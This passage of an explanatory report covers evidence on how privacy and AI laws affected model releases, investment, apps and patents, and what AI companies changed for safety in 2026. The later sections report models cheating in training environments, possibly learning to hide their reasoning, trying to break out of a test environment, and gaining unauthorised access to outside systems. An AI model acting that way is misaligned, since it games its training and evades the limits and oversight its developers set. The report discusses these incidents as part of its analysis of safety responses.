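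The most common reason researchers gave for withholding a model was commercial. In 12 interviews, they argued that releasing a model that speeds up AI research would help competitors. They mentioned the shortage of computing power in ten interviews and the danger of powerful abilities spreading in only six. A company can have all these motives at once, so outsiders cannot assume that it delayed or withheld a model because of safety concerns.

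## What laws have done to releases, investment and patents

GovAI used public release dates for AI models in each country to find that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of 375 releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Its researchers tentatively attribute this mainly to data protection law, though companies often keep their reasons for holding back a model private.

Most other studies of actual laws also concern data protection, because the EU AI Act, unlike the GDPR, is too new to study. The closest test of the effect of talk about AI regulation is an experiment in which American managers read about laws that might affect them.

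### Late and missing models in Europe

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases in the study mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. A model that was late in both markets seems to count as two cases, because 11% of the 375 releases (about 41) and 7% (about 26) add up to nearly 68.

The researchers identified these causes from public sources, so they depended on what companies chose to disclose. This probably biases the results towards regulation, since companies would find it less embarrassing to blame a regulator than to admit to a shortage of chips. The researchers call regulation the primary cause in those 56 cases but allow that there may have been other causes. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes one of them, John Lidiard, as saying less tentatively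 that European regulation, "primarily the GDPR", had led companies to delay or withhold models.

Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models. This supports the idea that data protection law caused delays, because faces and voices identify people. Delays also became rarer over time. Regulators may have helped by explaining how data protection law applies to language models, but the companies were also becoming more commercial and building better compliance teams, which could also explain the change.

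Meta had the highest rate, with about 26% of its models reaching the EU late or not at all, compared with 15% for the UK. In 2024 it decided to release a version of Llama that handles several kinds of data in the UK but not the EU, although their data protection laws are similar, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. The wording of the law therefore cannot explain the decision by itself. GovAI's researchers think the EU enforced its rules more aggressively and was slower to clarify them. Meta may also have wanted to pressure EU regulators, which release dates cannot rule out.

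Companies blame different laws for their delays. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) lists the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. GovAI found no release that the AI Act had clearly delayed, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could still create barriers.

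Release dates don't capture some effects of law. If a company drops a feature everywhere because of European rules, Americans don't get it either, so no gap appears between the two markets. Counting delays also gives a minor model the same weight as the best one. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time, and the EU waited for one only once, for the web app of Claude 3 Opus.

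GovAI recorded no delays of publicly released models in early 2026, but this excludes several new models, including GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, that companies offered only to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation, citing the American export controls that cut off Mythos and Fable in June. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes a similar concern that Britain's critical infrastructure could lose a foreign model on another government's orders. These restrictions stem from fear of what the models can do, so they have more to do with the AI safety debate than the earlier delays over personal data did.

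GovAI's 11% may seem hard to reconcile with ACT's finding that 60% of small European firms had experienced delayed access to AI. But a firm needs only one delay to say yes. If each release had an independent 11% chance of being late and a firm wanted eight of them, the chance of at least one delay would be:

1 − 0.89⁸ ≈ 61%

The chance would be lower for a firm that wanted only ChatGPT, since Meta's models were late more often than others. But ACT's firms could also count AI features in phones and other products, which GovAI did not study. The two results are compatible, and neither shows that most models reach Europe late.

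### Venture investment after the GDPR

Investors' reactions to the GDPR help test the claim that European rules drive capital away. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after the law took effect in May 2018. The data came from the commercial databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*.

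After the GDPR took effect, European ventures had fewer deals and raised less money relative to the comparison groups. The effect was strongest for newer companies, companies that rely on data and companies that sell to consumers. A law on personal data should hurt data businesses most, so this pattern strengthens the case that the GDPR was responsible.

The size of the effect is less certain. The EU had 26.1% fewer deals a month and raised 33.8% less per deal, according to a PR Newswire release from Data Catalyst, which supported the research. If both figures apply to the same deals, total investment was about half what it would otherwise have been. AdExchanger, reporting on the published article, put the relative fall in investment at 36%.

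Such comparisons can exaggerate Europe's loss if money moves from one group to the other. Suppose the EU and the United States each receive €100 million, and the GDPR leads investors to move €10 million from the EU to the United States. The EU then receives €90 million and the United States €110 million, a gap of €20 million, although the EU has lost only €10 million.

Some money probably did move in this way. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found, using data from 2014 to 2019, that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and favoured ventures closer to home. They also took part in more joint deals, particularly ones led by European investors, which offset some of the decline. A later version of the paper (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also found that American investors became less likely to lead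 European deals or to invest alone. European start-ups may therefore have lost some foreign money and some of the help that foreign investors give in evaluating companies and arranging finance.

The EU adopted the GDPR two years before it applied, and Jia, Jin and Wagman found considerably smaller effects on venture investment during those two years than afterward. Investors may have ignored the law until it applied, or waited to see how strict it would be. If they treat the AI Act similarly, Europe's record AI funding in 2025 is weak evidence of what investors will do after the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. However, their study covers only the GDPR's early effects, and investors may have returned once companies had learned to comply.

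### Apps that left or never appeared

The GDPR also seems to have reduced the number of products available. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of existing apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

The GDPR can make an app not worth building even if it would be worth keeping once built. Suppose a new app would cost €10,000 to build and should earn €12,000. If the GDPR adds €1,500 to the cost and reduces revenue by €1,000, the developer would lose €500 and does not build it. The developer of an existing app has already paid to build it, so its remaining revenue only has to cover the cost of complying. The apps that developers withdraw are therefore mostly ones that earn very little.

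Losing new apps can be more harmful because developers can't tell which ones will succeed. Suppose 1,000 new apps would include ten hits. Developers who could recognise the hits in advance could launch half as many apps and still produce all ten. If success were pure luck, they would produce only five. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total, which suggests the law prevented successful apps as well as useless ones.

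They estimate from these results that consumers will eventually lose 32% of their benefit from apps. The estimate does not put a value on privacy, and NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that apps became less intrusive after the law took effect. Part of that improvement continued an earlier trend.

The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. The GDPR covers any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so the researchers could hardly find apps that the law did not affect. If Google had also removed abandoned apps in the same months, a before-and-after comparison would have counted those removals as an effect of the GDPR. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) makes this objection, adds that the study lacks a key variable and concludes that the study probably overestimates the exits.

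Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the market, but its results make it hard to argue that all the app exits had other causes.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

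On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the ban came suddenly and covered only one country, researchers could compare Italians with their neighbours.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it. The total output of experienced programmers in Italy did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record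 any output in the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work improved.

ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, so losing access to it may have saved beginners the time they would have spent finding and fixing its mistakes. Losing the far better tools of 2026 would probably not help programmers in the same way.

The 2024 paper replaced a version with a more dramatic result. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban. That figure covered only software releases by users who had listed a company or other organisation on their profile. These users had about a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the ban reduced it by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output did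 not change significantly, and releases soon recovered. The 50% figure is therefore poor evidence that the ban halved programmers' productivity.

The ban was also easy to work around. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, remained available, as did the new chatbots Claude and Bard. Some Italians used virtual private networks to hide their location. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one tool when substitutes were available, and its results would be a poor guide to the effects of a ban on all AI models.

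Evidence from share prices is less encouraging. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore compared the stock market values of Italian firms across industries during the ChatGPT ban and concluded that it had harmed them, according to Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023). Share prices depend on what investors expect for years ahead, so the harm may reflect fear of further bans, even if most employees could manage without ChatGPT for a month.

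### How managers react to news of AI laws

Talk of regulation could slow AI adoption even if no new law followed. In August 2019, Lee, Larsen and colleagues tested this on 1,245 managers at American health care, retail and transport businesses with at least 50 employees (*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, 2019).

Each manager read one of several short texts, assigned at random. The control group read that companies need to think about strategy, transparency, bias, safety and privacy when they adopt AI. The other groups read about laws instead. The managers then said in how many business processes they would adopt AI over the next year, on a scale from zero to "ten or more". The average was 3.4.

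| What managers read about | Effect on planned adoption |
|---|---|
| A general AI law, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act | 0.55 fewer processes, a fall of about 16% |
| The approach of their own industry's regulator | No significant effect |
| Existing law, such as liability for negligence | A significant fall, at least as large as for the general law |
| A Californian data privacy law | A significant fall, but only after adjusting for differences between managers and firms |

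Reminding managers of their existing legal duties discouraged them at least as much as news of a general AI law did. Lee and colleagues think the managers were unsure how existing law applies to AI. The finding complicates the case against new AI laws, including Will Rinehart's view that Congress should rely on existing law first.

They also conclude that rules for a particular industry do less harm than general ones. That is plausible, but health care managers read that their regulator aimed to approve AI products before sale, while transport managers read that theirs wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation. Combining such different texts makes it hard to tell whether managers prefer industry rules or lenient ones.

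The fall in planned adoption came mainly from firms with revenue below $10 million. Most of these firms would probably have been exempt from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have applied to firms with revenue of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers. News of a law may therefore deter firms that the law would not cover.

In the experiment, managers who read about any of the laws rated safety and accidents as more important. Those who read about the general law also allocated three percentage points more of the AI budget to AI strategy, whose average share was about 15%. They offset this mainly by planning to spend less on training employees and buying AI software, and their total AI budgets did not change significantly. The experiment does not show whether firms would spend more on safety.

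But no item in the budget question was about safety. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the study, describes the strategy spending as "including ethical issues", but the managers had seen a broader option, to develop an AI strategy compatible with the company's overall business strategy. Some may have had safety reviews in mind, and others lawyers or marketing.

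Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the researchers, acknowledges that their experiment measured intentions, not behaviour. Managers answered minutes after reading a text, three years before ChatGPT. Because the control group also read about possible harms from AI, the experiment isolates the effect of reading about law and cannot show whether warnings about AI would discourage managers without any mention of law.

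Later experiments come closer to that question. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed short videos to about 2,000 managers in the United States and the UK (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025). A video on evidence that AI may replace workers reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with the one in two expected if the video had no effect. A video on AI's productivity benefits had no significant effect on average.

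Other experiments suggest that the content of a warning matters. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) found that managers abandoned AI for human review after reading that algorithmic bias was inescapable. Arguments that compared AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation raised by 9.4 percentage points the share of German tax advisers who planned to adopt AI, perhaps because they feared falling behind.

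These experiments provide more support than Jensen Huang has for his claim that frightening talk deters people from AI. But they tested messages about jobs and bias, while Huang was complaining about predictions of catastrophe. Around three-quarters of the managers in the 2025 experiment also said that their teams used AI at least weekly, so whatever they had heard before the experiment had not kept them away from it.

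### Patents after three EU packages

If European regulation stifles invention, patenting might fall after a major new law. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper from July, looked for such a fall after the GDPR, the AI Act and the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme). It counted applications to the European Patent Office in the technologies that each set of policies concerned.

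| Package | Technology | Growth in EU applications | Growth in US applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Computer security and encryption | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| Green Deal | Climate technology | 20.2% | 3.2% |
| AI Act | Core AI methods | 97.9% | 78.6% |

EU patenting did not fall after any of the packages of laws. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the case for deregulation has no empirical support. But patenting might have grown faster without the new laws.

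The AI figures provide almost no evidence about the effect of the AI Act itself. Tomić and Dragičević date the Act from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021, three years before the EU adopted it, and compare patenting in 2021 alone with the average for 2016–20. Inventors must have done much of the work behind the 2021 applications before they could read the proposal. Steady growth of 28% a year would alone produce a rise of about 97% on this measure.

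The EU also combined its green and AI rules with public money, including a €43 billion programme for computer chips. Tomić and Dragičević could not separate the effects of regulation and industrial policy because the two were so closely correlated (above 0.95). They therefore present the green and AI results as the combined effect of rules and subsidies.

The GDPR is a better test because the EU did not introduce a matching subsidy for privacy technology. EU patenting of this technology grew by 25 percentage points less than American patenting. To check whether the law was responsible, Tomić and Dragičević built a "synthetic EU", a weighted average of the United States (70%) and Japan (30%), which had followed a similar path before 2018. After 2018, privacy technology's share of patents was 4.6 percentage points lower in the real EU than in the synthetic one.

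They then repeated the calculation for each of 11 other countries, treating each as if it had adopted the GDPR. The EU's fall ranked third out of 12, so a fall this large could easily be due to chance. But the test was too weak to meet the usual 5% standard whatever the result, because even a first-place ranking would occur by chance one time in 12, or about 8% of the time.

The EU's disadvantage disappears when Tomić and Dragičević count only patents they consider high-quality. These grew by 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States, which they take as a sign that the GDPR discouraged trivial patents and encouraged valuable ones. But they count a patent as high-quality if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors come from at least three. A patent with inventors in Germany, France and Belgium would qualify, but one with inventors in three US states would not. More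 cooperation within Europe would therefore raise this measure even if the inventions were no better.

Patents are also a rough proxy for innovation. A start-up that builds a popular product on someone else's model may have nothing to patent, and laboratories may prefer to keep their training methods secret. A privacy law like the GDPR should encourage security and encryption technologies, so any damage would be more likely to appear among advertising businesses and consumer apps.

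Tomić and Dragičević also examine why the EU spends a smaller share of its income on research and development than the United States. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they estimate that the strictness of regulation explains about 2% of the gap, with an uncertainty range of −4% to nearly 10%. Fragmented capital markets explain 51%, the mix of industries 48% and public research spending 34%. With two smaller factors included, the shares add up to about 155% because the causes overlap.

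The 2% figure is evidence that strict regulation in general is not the main cause of Europe's research gap. It is not an estimate of the effect of AI rules, because it is based on a broad OECD index of product market regulation. The other factors may also include some effects of law. For example, differences between national laws can help keep capital markets fragmented.

Research spending supports the same cautious conclusion. The gap between the EU and the United States grew steadily from 0.82% of GDP in 2005 to 1.40% in 2023, and it did not start growing faster after any of the three packages. This makes the gap hard to attribute to a law that arrived near the end of that period.

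The paper's evidence against a brain drain is weaker. Between 2018 and 2022, European applicants filed 22 to 47 more AI patents a year with inventors in the United States than American applicants filed with inventors in the EU. But the records list inventors by where they live, so a French researcher who has moved to California counts as an American inventor, and the comparison cannot detect people who left.

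### From privacy rules to safety rules

Little of this evidence concerns AI safety law in force.

| Evidence | Rules involved | Purpose of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI on releases | Chiefly the GDPR | Privacy |
| Jia, Jin and Wagman on investment | The GDPR | Privacy |
| Janßen and colleagues on apps | The GDPR | Privacy |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky on programmers | A ban based on the GDPR | Privacy |
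| Lee and colleagues on managers | Proposed and existing American laws | Mixed, including safety, bias and privacy |
| Tomić and Dragičević on patents | The GDPR, the Green Deal and the proposed AI Act | Privacy, climate and AI safety |

Safety law would probably impose some of the same costs as privacy law. In Janßen's survey, 85% of developers complained of administrative burdens, and small firms have to pay for paperwork whether a law concerns privacy or safety. Other costs are specific to privacy law. Of the developers who earned money from advertising, 38% said their revenue had fallen under the GDPR, which restricts the use of personal data to target adverts. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities would not reduce advertising revenue in this way.

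Frontier safety laws also cover far fewer firms than the GDPR. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers only a few large developers, while the GDPR applies to almost any company with customers in the EU. A broad fall in venture deals is therefore much less likely after a frontier safety law, unless investors misunderstand whom it covers, as the managers of small firms may have done.

Privacy law can even delay safety measures. Taylor Wessing quotes a Meta vice-president who said European regulation "can sometimes slow down the launch of safety and integrity tools like this". Attributing that delay to the AI safety debate would be a mistake, since the tool was itself meant to make Meta's services safer.

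The AI Act's high-risk duties are more like the GDPR, because they will apply to ordinary companies as well as the largest AI developers. After December 2027, researchers could compare investment in start-ups that sell high-risk systems with investment in similar start-ups that don't, if the EU does not move the date again.

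## What AI companies changed in response to safety concerns

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had paused the training of new models, though no regulator had ordered them to. Companies' earlier safety measures had mostly concerned the tests and safeguards that a finished model needed before release. The two companies added pauses during training, which can affect how fast frontier models advance. Anthropic had started in the spring, months before the incidents and the staff statement that are usually credited with prompting the companies' pauses.

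### Promises made before 2026

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These policies are mostly conditional promises. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing it or, for the most dangerous abilities, before developing it further. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had one of these abilities, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

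Other companies were slower or less thorough. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline and completed the framework in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on the model. California's S.B. 53 now requires the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals do. Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the danger has changed and then publicly disclose that it is lowering them. Anthropic had adopted a similar clause in 2024, reasoning that its restraint would achieve little once someone else had released an equally dangerous model. In early 2026 it dropped its original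 promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. It now commits to delaying dangerous work while it is ahead, but not after its rivals have caught up.

The reasoning makes sense for a single company, but if every company has such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards.

Competition also seems to have shortened safety tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation may speed up routine checks, but it is less likely to speed up the search for dangers that nobody has thought of.

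OpenAI fell furthest short on its best-known promise. In July 2023 it promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to its share. The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 1.25% of the total four years later.

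### The steps of 2026

| When | Company | Step | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Undid three days of training on Mythos Preview | The model was learning to cheat |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Faulty tasks were outpacing its checks |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Risks were growing faster than its defences |
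| By mid-August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face breach and a new model's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training for several weeks | The July incidents |
| September | OpenAI | Postponed its share offering | Unfinished safety work |
| October | Anthropic | Began to admit outside evaluators | Public accountability |
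| November | OpenAI | Agreed pilot assessments with four outside organisations | The White House accord |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models and announced a 14-day waiting period | A "higher standard of safety" |

A company's stated reason is a good place to start, but it may leave out commercial motives.

### Anthropic's precautions in the spring

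Reinforcement learning takes place in "environments", which are practice tasks with scored results. A model that learns to cheat in them may also cheat in other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff noticed in February that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that had no reviewer. They went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the environments before resuming training.

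By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which could teach them to hide their actual thinking. During the April freeze, it rebuilt the system and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

A later experiment suggests that these repairs mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The public models that Anthropic tested misbehaved less.

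Anthropic also had a commercial reason to fix its environments, since customers dislike a coding assistant that cheats. No law or public incident forced it to act. The safety debate may have contributed indirectly, since some people look for this kind of cheating because they fear where it could lead.

Also in April, Anthropic began transferring about 150 product engineers, nearly 3% of its staff judging by Andrew Trask's estimates for the July statement. The product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic's security team had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company was using AI agents on a scale its controls could not handle.

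Anthropic says that it transferred staff to security work in early April and that most teams had met their security targets by early summer. The July incidents therefore cannot have caused the transfer, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presents it alongside the changes that followed them. The transfer probably delayed product features more than frontier research, but some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning for a time.

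### The summer pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported a related incident in August.

OpenAI took broader measures, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the breach, it stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these functions one workload at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run and much of the work on an upcoming model called Astra were still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued.

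OpenAI's other reason, besides the breach, was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The framework requires strong safeguards during development for a Critical model, but only before release for a model one level below. This voluntary policy from 2023 may therefore have helped to slow training in 2026. It is hard to tell how much, because OpenAI would probably have tightened its security anyway after its models had just broken into another company's systems.

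Some of the cost continues after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it). If a research team has a fixed amount of computing power and spends all of it on monitored inference, it can do about 17% less work:

1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 17%

The loss is smaller if the team spends part of its computing power on work that needs no monitoring. None of this fulfils the 2023 promise, because the 20% is used for monitoring the models rather than for safety research.

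Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic says the pause covered only higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. The company also stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. By the end of August, it had resumed most of the training, although some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

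### Did the staff statement cause the pauses?

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and two days before Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the statement. A commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the statement.

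The staff statement probably did not prompt OpenAI's restrictions on its models, since OpenAI imposed them immediately after the breach, before the staff had published anything. Anthropic paused after the statement, but by then it had also found incidents of its own, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. A rival's failure therefore led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards, whereas the competitor clauses provide for relaxing them.

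Google DeepMind and Meta provide a rough comparison. Their employees also signed the statement, but neither company had disclosed a similar incident. By 2 September, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed training pauses, as one would expect if incidents were the main cause. However, four companies are too few to prove this. Google or Meta could have paused training without disclosing it, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies.

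In early June, before the incidents, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing AI down, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Within three months, both companies had slowed part of their own work without waiting for a government to act.

The statement may still have affected how long the pauses lasted and how much the companies disclosed. OpenAI used the word "pacing" in the title of its announcement, and Anthropic mentioned the statement in its own. Both companies were preparing to sell shares and had reason to show the public that they could control their models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not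 "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Models and shares held back

Both companies have also delayed things other than training. *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. The stated reason was the model's hacking ability, though no incident had yet occurred. Restricting access also saves computing power, so safety may not have been the only motive.

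Huamani and Chan reported in September that OpenAI had postponed its share offering. This is weaker evidence of a slowdown than a training pause would be. OpenAI could keep raising private money, and a company without public shareholders may find it easier to accept delays. OpenAI may also have had ordinary financial reasons to wait.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. The company will wait longer if its safety work is behind schedule by then. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident or security concern prompted the decision.

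Anthropic is delaying its next AI model to allow time for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, building highly restricted computing clusters, cleaning up training data and replacing outside software with its own. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that smaller-scale research will continue and that Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it.

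Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security indefinitely, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that they came from the teams that build its models. Moving them should slow frontier research more directly than the transfer of product engineers in April, unless AI agents can take over much of their work.

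*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures catch up. This pause is separate from the training delay. At first it affects only models that Anthropic has already trained, because a model that does not enter pretraining until January could not have reached customers in December anyway.

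Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, a shorter version of the 60- to 90-day period that Amodei wants the law to require (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

No incident explains these steps, which makes debate and reputation more likely causes. Anthropic's critics had grown louder in November. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios had reported fears among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI about unreleased models. But Anthropic may have planned the delay before any of this.

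Amodei gives another motive, calling the steps a "demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning the principles he wants Congress to enact. On this account, Anthropic acted partly to influence a law that Congress has not yet passed. Taking the steps voluntarily also makes it harder for opponents to argue that such a law would be unworkable.

ABC News reports that the company's shares rose by 15.9% that day. This does not show that investors like delays, because they may have had other reasons to buy. Nolan mentions unconfirmed rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have excited some buyers. Others may have hoped that regulation would protect the leading companies.

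### Outside evaluators

Until recently, external testers often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such a test cannot catch a model that causes harm inside the company months earlier. Apollo's business is testing AI models, so it benefits from demand for more access, but the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a model's development, supports its argument.

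On 12 September, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. The speed of his reply suggests that competition over reputation can lead companies to match each other's safety promises, though not necessarily to keep them.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators from the non-profit METR received employee-like access and can publish their conclusions without the company's approval. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. METR had separately agreed to investigate the July incidents for an initial eight weeks, during which Anthropic staff could share confidential information with it.

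OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four partners. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

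OpenAI gives each evaluation team the access it agrees the team needs for its task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's conditions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

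Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes it as much more restrictive. The right to report a refusal still has some value because it lets others see when the company evades a question. But evaluators who can examine only what the company has agreed to may never find out which questions they need to ask.

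Money could compromise evaluators at either company. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet it acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Mowshowitz considers Goodfire's project at OpenAI close to contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

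Evaluators could slow a company by publishing something that embarrasses it or by showing that it has broken a promise, but their presence alone does not slow it. METR has already published one inconvenient estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### The White House accord and the companies that changed less

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are the six signatories of the White House accord of 29 September, which calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

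The accord does not limit how fast a company develops AI. An audit can be much narrower than the access METR has at Anthropic, because an auditor might only check whether a company followed its own procedures. The new minimum standards could make that check more demanding.

The accord repeated a promise that Anthropic and OpenAI had both made 17 days earlier, but it may have given OpenAI a weaker standard to meet. Voluntary agreements can do this when they set a minimum below what a company has already promised. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

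The accord could change more at the other four companies. Google DeepMind's public steps were far smaller than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, although its chief executive supported a slowdown. Meta's February 2025 framework allowed for stopping development of a model if the company could not reduce its risks. An outside auditor would at least make it easier to tell whether any of these companies had quietly improved its safety practices or had done nothing.

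### Customers who ask for evidence

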